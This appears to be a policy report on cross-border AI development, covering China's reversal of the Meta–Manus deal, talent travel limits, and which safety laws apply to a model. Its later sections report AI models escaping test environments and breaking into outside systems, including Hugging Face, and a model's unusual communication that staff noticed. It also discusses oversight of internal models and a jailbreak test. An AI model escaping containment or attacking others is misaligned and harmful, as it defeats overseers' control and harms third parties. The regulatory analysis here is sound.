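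China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official clearance before sending "important data" abroad, so a foreign laboratory that works with Chinese hospital records may have to train its models inside the country. Such rules matter much less to a laboratory that uses public web text.

Tax relief gives companies a reason to stay. China lets a company deduct its research spending twice, so at the standard 25% tax rate, $100 of research saves $50 in tax instead of $25. A company doing contract research for someone else can't claim the extra deduction, so a foreign company's Chinese affiliate usually can't claim it if a parent abroad owns the results.

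| Power | What it acts on | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology export licences | Code, designs and know-how | Skills that engineers carry in their heads |
| Data rules | Files held in the country | Research that uses public data |
| Takeover review | Companies and their investors | Engineers who resign and join a foreign firm |
| Travel limits | Founders, engineers and their families | People who already live abroad |
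| Subsidies and tax relief | Company budgets | Companies that leave for political reasons |

A technology-transfer requirement applies when a foreign company wants to enter the market. The powers in the table also apply when a company, foreign or Chinese, wants to leave, and China used several of them on Manus.

### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent that can research a market, write code or analyse data with little supervision. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, built the early version. The company's founder, Xiao Hong, had previously started a software business in Wuhan. Butterfly Effect set up a Singapore company around 2023, so it had a foreign structure long before Meta was interested.

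Manus opened to invited users in March 2025, and demand was so high that people resold their invitations. According to *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (Geopolitechs), engineers disagreed about whether it was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of other companies' models and tools. The company never disclosed enough to settle the question, which makes it hard to judge how much technology China later stood to lose.

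That spring, the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites a report that the US Treasury was examining this investment. American rules limited both investment in Chinese AI and sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, so Butterfly Effect had good reason to stop being a Chinese company. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its staff in China to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

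On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which the press put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said that Manus would close its remaining operations in China.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfer and takeovers. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and a co-founder, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned the two, who lived in Singapore, about possible violations of investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this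 as guidance, which is weaker than a formal exit ban. Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter.

In a one-sentence decision issued on 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement did not name Meta.

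### The legal ground

The NDRC acted under China's rules for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign investors must notify the government before they take control of a Chinese business in fields such as key technologies and important internet services. An investor with less than half of the shares can still have control if it can strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, or about five months. The government can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and Chinese law allows no appeal. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, the government can order them to undo it.

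Why these rules applied to a Singapore company is less obvious. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Chambers suggests that the NDRC treated Manus as one continuous project that began in Beijing and kept the same product, technology and team when it moved. On this reading, Meta was indirectly taking control of a Chinese project, even though it was buying shares in a Singapore company. The phrase "Manus project" fits that interpretation, but the NDRC published no reasoning. Manus reported having no employees in China by December, so a court might have asked what was left there for Meta to invest in, but without an appeal no Chinese court could consider the question.

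Zhou infers several motives for the decision, including concern about losing AI technology, concern about the transfer of data, and a wish to discourage companies from moving to Singapore to avoid Chinese rules. Zhou thinks the sale raised serious export-control problems because Manus had developed its technology largely in China. Chambers is more cautious because the public evidence does not show that the export catalogue covers this technology. Many lawyers had still expected the government to use export controls. A security review was probably easier because it did not require officials to identify a controlled technology that had crossed the border, and the rules already let them reverse a completed deal.

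Other governments also act against companies based abroad. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to give up assets connected with Musical.ly, which it had bought three years earlier. Musical.ly was a Shanghai-based video app with many American users. Congress later passed a law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. A congressional committee published its reasons, and ByteDance took its case to the Supreme Court, where it lost in January 2025. But Meta had no comparable way to challenge the Manus decision. It may have negotiated before the decision, since Chinese rules let the parties change a deal during the review. Chambers thinks talks probably failed, though neither side has confirmed this.

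### Why China could enforce the order

The founders were in China and, by most accounts, unable to leave. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Tencent and HongShan (also called HSG), two of the investors that sold to Meta, do much of their business in China and could not easily ignore its regulators. Meta also stood to lose revenue, because Chinese exporters spend heavily on advertising on its social networks, even though China blocks them.

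None of the parties has explained which of these pressures mattered most. The founders' trip to Beijing may have been decisive, because China would have had much less power over them if they had stayed in Singapore. A buyer without Chinese customers could perhaps have defied the order if the founders and investors also had no remaining ties to China. Few Chinese start-ups cut their ties that completely, and doing so usually means giving up Chinese engineers and investors.

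### What the parties could not undo

By the time of the order, Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the investors had received their money. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta cut off Manus staff's access to its internal data systems at the beginning of June. Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described plans for a $2 billion buyback.

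Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had to satisfy "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reports that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back from Meta. Manus told some users to back up their work because it would delete some data going back to late December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026).

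The parties could return shares and money, and Meta could close accounts and delete files, but Meta's engineers could not forget what they had learned from Manus staff. The two companies had been together for more than five months when Meta cut off access. If Manus's advantage lay in combining existing models well, a few conversations with its engineers might have conveyed much of it.

Manus did well after Meta's exit. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that its parent company raised more than US$500 million in October, in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Its revenue had reportedly grown to an annual rate of about $500 million by June. The company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later. That would put more of Manus under Chinese law than before Meta bought it, although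 the order did not require the company to return to China.

Chambers defends the decision as protection for China's AI industry, since American companies might buy promising competitors just to remove them. But founders and investors also start companies in the hope of selling them. According to Gordon, they now have little access to American money and chips if they stay in China, and if they leave, the government may block a later sale. Some may set up abroad from the beginning, and China would then lose them sooner. Manus could raise money at home because it was famous and already had large revenues, but a younger company might struggle more.

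The effect on other companies will be hard to measure because, as Geopolitechs explains, companies often sound out Chinese officials before filing anything, then change or abandon a deal that looks risky. Around the time of the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that China was considering a rule requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment. Moonshot AI and ByteDance had reportedly received warnings.

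### Travel limits on AI staff

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. In May 2026, people familiar with the policy told Bloomberg that officials had extended the restrictions to leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries the report, says that these staff now need approval before each trip. Previously, some only had to report their plans. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, so the list could include a brilliant junior researcher but not a senior manager.

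New border rules followed on 15 September. Officials can now stop people from leaving China if they suspect a breach of export or technology trade rules that could endanger the country's industries or technology, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The Japanese news agency Kyodo reports that the rules also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, although it was unclear how officials would enforce them. Later that month, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel. Engineers are less likely to stay abroad if their families have to remain in China.

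Export licences don't cover unwritten know-how, which travel limits can keep in China. But researchers can easily avoid these limits early in their careers, because officials can only restrict people they have identified as important. A student who expects to become one of those people has a reason to leave before that happens. Chinese companies may also find it harder to hire researchers from abroad who fear they won't be able to leave again.

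### When foreign laboratories close

Foreign companies have been reducing their research in China for their own reasons. IBM told staff in August 2024 that it was closing its research and development there, which affected more than 1,000 people (ITIF dates the closure to 2025). IBM had already shut its basic research laboratory in China a few years earlier, so most of the people affected were developing and testing products. Managers said the work would move to other countries.

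In May 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 of its staff in China to consider moving to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. Most were Chinese engineers working on cloud computing and AI, and they were free to refuse. Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025, seven years after opening it. One of the laboratory's scientists attributed the closure to tension between the United States and China. Amazon was also cutting jobs elsewhere in its cloud business at the time.

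Transferring engineers affects China differently from closing a laboratory. If 200 of Microsoft's 800 engineers accepted a transfer, China would lose 200 people and Microsoft would keep all 800. When Amazon closed its laboratory, it lost the team, and most of the researchers could look for work without leaving Shanghai. A company that wants to keep its know-how from Chinese competitors therefore does better to move its engineers than to dismiss them.

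There is little public information about where these engineers went. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory gives some indication, since researchers who left while it was still open joined companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Amazon's researchers were looking for work when Chinese companies were competing hard for AI staff, so many probably joined local firms. The prospects for IBM's engineers were less certain, because Chinese banks and state companies had been replacing foreign systems with domestic ones, which made experience with IBM's products less valuable. Some may have moved into different work, in which case neither IBM nor its Chinese competitors benefited much from their training.

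When a company closes a laboratory, the host country loses a place to train new graduates, and its researchers lose contact with colleagues at headquarters who may know of unpublished methods. But by 2025 graduates in China had many other places to learn, so the country probably gained more from the experienced staff whom foreign companies released than it lost in future training.

The closures may also look larger than they are. ITIF reports that research spending by US companies' affiliates in mainland China and Hong Kong more than doubled after adjusting for inflation, from just over $3 billion in 2014 to nearly $7 billion in 2023. Their total employment fell every year from 2016 to 2023 except 2021, but that count includes factory workers, so it does not show that research teams were shrinking. The figures end before the withdrawals of 2024 and 2025.

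China's travel rules could change how companies leave. If officials refuse to let important engineers move to Vancouver or Seattle, a foreign company can only keep the team in China or dismiss it. ITIF's argument that American laboratories give talented people a way out of the Chinese system would then apply mostly to those who leave early.

### India's bargaining position

In 2018 Walmart bought 77% of Flipkart, India's largest online retailer, for $16 billion. Like Manus, Flipkart was started in its founders' home country and had a parent company in Singapore. India allowed the sale. Since 2012, its tax law has covered sales of foreign companies whose value comes mainly from Indian assets, so India may claim part of the proceeds. An online retailer is less sensitive than an AI developer, but India also has no general security review like the one China used on Manus. An American company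 can usually buy an Indian software firm without government approval, though investors from China have needed it since 2020.

India would also find it hard to keep its engineers at home by law. In 1978 its Supreme Court held that the right to travel abroad is part of personal liberty, so the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's passport. American visa limits have done more than any Indian rule to keep Indian engineers in India.

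Controls on code would make even less sense, because many Indian offices exist solely to send code to foreign companies. Suppose a global capability centre spends $100 on engineering and charges its parent $115. At a tax rate of about 25%, India collects nearly $4 in company tax on the $15 profit. India also gains from the engineers' income tax and spending, but the parent owns the software.

India's greatest strength is the size of its workforce, because foreign companies could not quickly find so many engineers elsewhere. In the tax example above, work that costs $79 after tax in the United States costs $44 in a country with half the wages. India could in theory add up to $35 to that cost before it became cheaper to move the work back to the United States, but companies would also compare India with other countries where engineers' wages are low. They could not move their existing offices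 at once, but they could easily open the next one in Poland or the Philippines.

India can also use access to its customers as leverage, as its central bank has done with payment companies. In 2018 the bank ordered them to store data on Indian transactions only in India, and in July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for not complying. The ban lasted about a year. India could set similar terms for AI companies that want to sell there, and it is already the second-largest market for Anthropic's chat service.

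That threat is weaker for AI because India has no frontier model of its own. If it blocked American models, Indian banks and software firms would have to use less capable ones, many of them Chinese. By contrast, Mastercard's customers could easily switch to Visa or to RuPay, an Indian card network. China can be tougher with foreign AI companies because it has several strong developers, and it also has some control over who buys them. Reviewing takeovers would not let India stop Google or Microsoft from moving a project out of Bengaluru, since both companies are already American.

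India could still ask for more in return for its incentives. Its existing computing capacity is underused, so a promise of more chips may be less valuable than a promise to train people. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory supervised doctoral students and helped universities design courses, and Indian states could require similar commitments in exchange for cheap land or tax relief for new offices. They would have to set these conditions before a company builds, because a state that adds them afterwards will have trouble attracting the next company.

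## Which safety rules apply when development crosses borders

Safety rules require a developer to check what its model can do, reduce the danger and report serious failures, whereas export licences and travel limits affect who can obtain a technology. A developer with staff in several countries may have to follow several sets of safety rules for one model, but almost none for another that it never sells.

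### Four ways a rule can reach a model

A government can regulate model development within its borders, the sale or use of models there, and companies headquartered there. A company can also adopt its own safety policy that applies wherever its staff work.

The EU AI Act applies mainly to models offered on the EU market. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, cover providers both inside and outside the EU (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, 2025). A company counts as a provider if it offers its model in the EU through an online interface, a download or a cloud service, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web.

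New York's RAISE Act covers powerful models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 defines a developer by the models it has trained, without specifying a location. California can most easily enforce the law against companies with offices in the state, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These three companies also have their own safety policies, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions each ability calls for. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of its entry-level remote researchers. Such a policy can cover an office in India as easily as one in California, but the company can also rewrite it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy and follow it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), they must also publish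 any important change to it within 30 days.

### What the five texts require

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*), its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among these risks.

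The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

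California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety policy, publish a report on each new model before release, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and requires large developers to register with the state. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

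China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. Officials can block foreign services that break the rules. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A national standard details the tests, which require a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Many of the risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination or privacy, so it is quite different from the American laws on catastrophic harm.

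India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, create no binding duties for developers. They rely on existing law and voluntary measures, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". Indian developers must still obey laws on data, consumer protection and cybersecurity, but none of these laws requires them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

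### One model in four places

Suppose a company called Calder has its headquarters in San Francisco and yearly revenue of $2 billion. It designs a model in California. Engineers at its Bengaluru office run part of the training on computers in Abu Dhabi, and the full training run takes 2 × 10^26 operations. Calder then sells access to the model in the European Union.

| Part of the project | Main safety text | What Calder must do |
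|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and design in San Francisco | SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety policy, report on the model before release, send the state regular risk summaries and report serious incidents |
| Training staff in Bengaluru | India's 2025 guidelines | Nothing binding that is specific to powerful models |
| Computers in Abu Dhabi | The UAE's voluntary AI charter of 2024 | Nothing binding under the charter, though American chip licences may carry security conditions |
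| Sales in the EU | EU AI Act | Document the model, test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and appoint a representative |
| Any later sales in New York | RAISE Act | Register and meet duties close to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Any later public service in China | Interim Measures | Pass a security assessment and register |

Calder would still be subject to SB 53 if it moved its computers to Abu Dhabi, because whether the law applies depends on who trained the model. Its duties in the EU also stay the same if its engineers move to Bengaluru. The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act would be about $60 million, while one violation of SB 53 would cost at most $1 million, or 0.05% of Calder's revenue. The European law therefore gives Calder a much stronger financial reason to comply.

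The Bengaluru engineers may have less legal protection than their colleagues in California. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger, but it does so through California's labour law, which generally does not cover work done outside the state. An engineer employed by Calder's Indian affiliate might therefore notice a problem during training and have no clear protection for reporting it to California. India's 2023 data protection act also exempts this kind of office from most duties when it processes foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign company.

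### Models used only inside a company

If Calder never releases its model, most of its legal duties no longer apply, but much of the danger may remain. Its researchers could use the model to write code, launch training runs and design the next model. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access than the versions customers get. A model can stay internal for a long time even if the company later sells it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

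California and New York require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and to send the state a confidential summary every three months. Developers must also review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a word neither law defines. The states don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

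Quarterly reports can also miss gradual changes. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then trains a little further every day through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The state would next hear about the system in the quarterly summary.

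It is harder to tell whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo sets out an argument that it does:

1. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union".
2. For general-purpose models, the main article on scope mentions only placing them on the market.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
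4. An internal research agent is such a system, because it needs tools and permissions as well as a model.

However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal processes. Zhang Ying (2026) concludes in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the Act has a structural gap for unreleased models because its duties depend on market release.

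The Act separately exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption would not cover a system meant to speed up the development of commercial models, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research on products. Kwon and Casper agree. A court could still struggle to draw the boundary at a company that publishes some of its research and also uses it in its products.

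Even if Pistillo is right, the argument covers only systems put into service "in the Union". If Calder gave an internal model to engineers in Dublin, it could be putting a system into service in the EU. If it gave the model only to engineers in San Francisco and Bengaluru, this argument would not apply. Calder could therefore keep its riskiest internal work out of the EU without giving up any European customers.

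### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The limits of the research exemption became a practical question in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to a Reuters report in Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

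Once it had enforcement powers, the Commission's AI Office asked more than 30 developers for information, according to Zhang Ying. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

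Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats the main arguments from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened in the Hugging Face case.

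Article 2(8) of the Act supports Scannell's starting point. It excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent reached another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a way to gather data on a system used for its intended purpose, and neither company intended to attack outsiders.

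The Commission could also rely on where the harm occurred. The Act covers some foreign companies if the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. However, Recital 22 describes this as output that a company intends for use there. An accidental attack does not fit that description well, even if it affects European customers.

A narrower case might be easier to win. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell powerful models in the EU, and the Act requires them to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks, including during development. If a test of a model they sold or were about to sell was badly contained, the Commission could treat this as a failure of risk assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the inquiries described a similar theory.

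It would work less well for a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act, but that companies might not have to report similar ones in future.

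On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Neither company had been found to have broken the law. Scannell's reading of the testing exclusion is the better one, so the Commission's safest route is to show that the companies neglected a model already on the European market. If the EU wants to regulate escapes by purely internal models, it would do better to amend the Act than to rely on a court accepting a broad reading.

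### Efficient models and open weights

The compute thresholds in safety laws have the same weakness as those in the American investment rules, because models below them keep getting more capable. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Calder's model is above both. But at Epoch AI's sixfold yearly rate of improvement, another developer could match it with fewer than 10^26 operations after about five months:

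t = ln(2 × 10^26 ÷ 10^26) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.39 years

After about 20 months, it could do so with fewer than 10^25. The new model would be as capable as Calder's, but its developer could avoid the extra duties in both places.

Legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. California requires its technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Both approaches depend on officials noticing a capable model in time. A threshold based on test results would follow the danger more closely than one based on compute. But compute is easy to estimate before training begins, whereas a company would have to run the tests before it knew whether the law applied, and it might be tempted to do them badly.

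Open-weight models are harder to regulate because a developer cannot recall them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* mentions an exemption for open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-weight version of Calder's model would still need testing. But once the weights were released, a user in another country could download them, remove the safeguards, and run the model on a private server without Calder knowing. SB 53 also applies to open-weight models, and it protects against this problem mainly through the work Calder must do before release.

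Another gap in China's Interim Measures is that they cover only services offered to the Chinese public. DeepSeek's own app needs approval in China, but the measures don't cover a Chinese company that publishes weights for use only in other countries. Users there might get a model that has passed no Chinese assessment, and they would not get any filters that the company adds to its own app.

### Whether companies move to escape safety rules

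One concern about strict AI rules is regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move development to countries with weaker rules. The strict country would then lose jobs and knowledge without becoming safer, since a dangerous model can cause harm across borders. Governments might also weaken their own rules to keep companies from leaving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies can also get around the purpose of the EU AI Act without moving, by using technically legal methods.

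The usual reply is that large markets export their standards. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers must follow European rules when serving them, and it may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. Whether it does so depends on how easily it can treat European customers separately. Calder could add a filter for European users alone more easily than it could train a second model for them, so European rules about training are more likely than rules about filters to affect customers elsewhere.

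#### Evidence from factories and medical trials

Polluting industry provides some of the best evidence on whether companies move. Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied American multinationals under the Clean Air Act. The law was stricter in counties that exceeded federal pollution limits, so Hanna could compare companies that had factories there with companies that did not. Tighter regulation led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but they did not especially favour developing countries.

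Environmental rules moved some production abroad, but most of it stayed. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found in 2018 that American factories had cut pollution mainly by producing the same goods more cleanly. Trade and changes in what the country produced explained much less of the drop in pollution.

Factories are an imperfect comparison. A steelmaker can leave a strictly regulated county and still sell its steel there, because the Clean Air Act applies to the factory. The main duties in the EU AI Act apply when a company sells its model, so Calder would gain nothing under the European rules by moving its headquarters to Dubai if it kept its European customers. It would gain more from moving if it used the model only internally.

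Clinical trials are closer to the European approach. A drug company can test a medicine abroad, but the trial must meet American standards if the company wants to use the results to sell the drug in the United States. In 2010, the inspector general of the US health department found that 80% of applications for drugs approved in the 2008 fiscal year included data from foreign trials. Yet the Food and Drug Administration had inspected only 0.7% of foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9% of those in the United States. These figures show that a regulator may find it much harder to check work in another country, even when its standards apply there. They aren't evidence that companies were escaping the rules, since companies also went abroad to find patients faster and spend less.

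#### What AI developers have done

In at least one clear case, an AI developer moved for looser safety rules, though the case involved self-driving cars. In December 2016, Uber began testing the cars in San Francisco without the required California permit, which cost $150 and obliged holders to report accidents and failures. After the state revoked their registrations, Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor had promised fewer rules. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver, but also criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

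Developers of language models have responded to strict rules in other ways. Google delayed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot until July 2023, months after the American launch, because of questions from the Irish data regulator. Meta has used licences that bar companies and people based in the EU from using some of its open-weight models directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but dropped the threat within days. Manus did move from China to Singapore, but its known reasons were access to American investors and chips.

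Uber could move a small fleet in a day, and the cars did not need Californian customers. A frontier developer would have to persuade hundreds of researchers to relocate and would still need a great deal of compute. Complying with SB 53 costs very little by comparison, so under the present laws a developer seems unlikely to move its whole company to avoid regulation. A company could much more easily move one risky project to an office or data centre where few rules apply, and outsiders might never learn of it.

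### Safety practice at American and Chinese developers

Published evidence from 2025 shows that the best American developers had more thorough safety practices than the leading Chinese ones. In July 2025, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek both got an F. By December the Chinese developers had risen to around D, about the same as Meta and xAI, so the difference was partly between companies and not just between countries.

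Companies score higher on the index for publishing documents, so a developer that tests carefully but reveals little will get a low grade. Direct tests of models avoid this problem. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, used a common trick for getting around safeguards, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

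DeepSeek gave a more favourable account the same month in a paper in *Nature*. It rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when R1 was combined with the filters in DeepSeek's service. Both findings could be right, because ordinary harmful requests are easier to refuse than requests designed to defeat the safeguards, and because downloaded copies of R1 don't include the filters.

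Chinese developers have made some formal promises. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic commitments that December. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. The framework resembles the policies of American developers, but other Chinese companies do not have to adopt it.

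Incidents in 2026 make American practice look less reliable. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests. Zhang Ying writes that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication by a model in May but let its training continue. The EU's scientific advisers warned that leading developers had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. These cases do not show that American developers were more careless than Chinese ones, because the American companies disclosed the incidents, and a company that tests or publishes less will report fewer of them.

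Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Four months later, Moonshot AI publicly released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at simulated network attacks. The restriction gave defenders some time to prepare, but it could not keep that level of ability from the public for long.

### Who can test the models

Safety laws work better when a government can check a company's claims. Public bodies in China, India and the United States differ in both technical skill and legal power.

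CAISI has tested frontier models from both the United States and China. It can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an American model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such testing in 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. No law gives it a general right to inspect their internal models. The Commerce Department can threaten export restrictions, as it did in 2026, but this is a crude way to get access for a safety test.

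China has much stronger legal powers over AI services offered to the public. Its internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, and officials can refuse approval until a company fixes its model. This gives officials a lot of experience with testing, mostly of the content that models produce for the public. In 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association to address catastrophic risks. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members have strong researchers, but the association is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

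India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, also as a network of universities and other partners. The IndiaAI Mission originally set aside about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.4 million) over five years for safe and trusted AI, or about 0.2% of its budget. That can support useful research on bias or Indian languages, but it would not pay for a large team to examine frontier models. The institute also has no power to enter Calder's office in Bengaluru and test the models its engineers are training there.

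The EU has the broadest powers over foreign developers. Rules in force since 10 August 2026 set out how the Commission can get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before these powers took effect, the EU had to spend months asking Anthropic for access to a Mythos model. The EU's AI Office had about 140 staff earlier in 2026, including 40 who worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reports. Forty people may be enough to examine a few models closely, but probably not to follow constant changes at more than 30 developers.

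If Calder trained its model only for internal use, none of these bodies would be certain to test it. India and the UAE could see the staff and the computers, but they have little power or capacity to examine the model. California would receive a summary written by Calder.

### What the Paris Call would change

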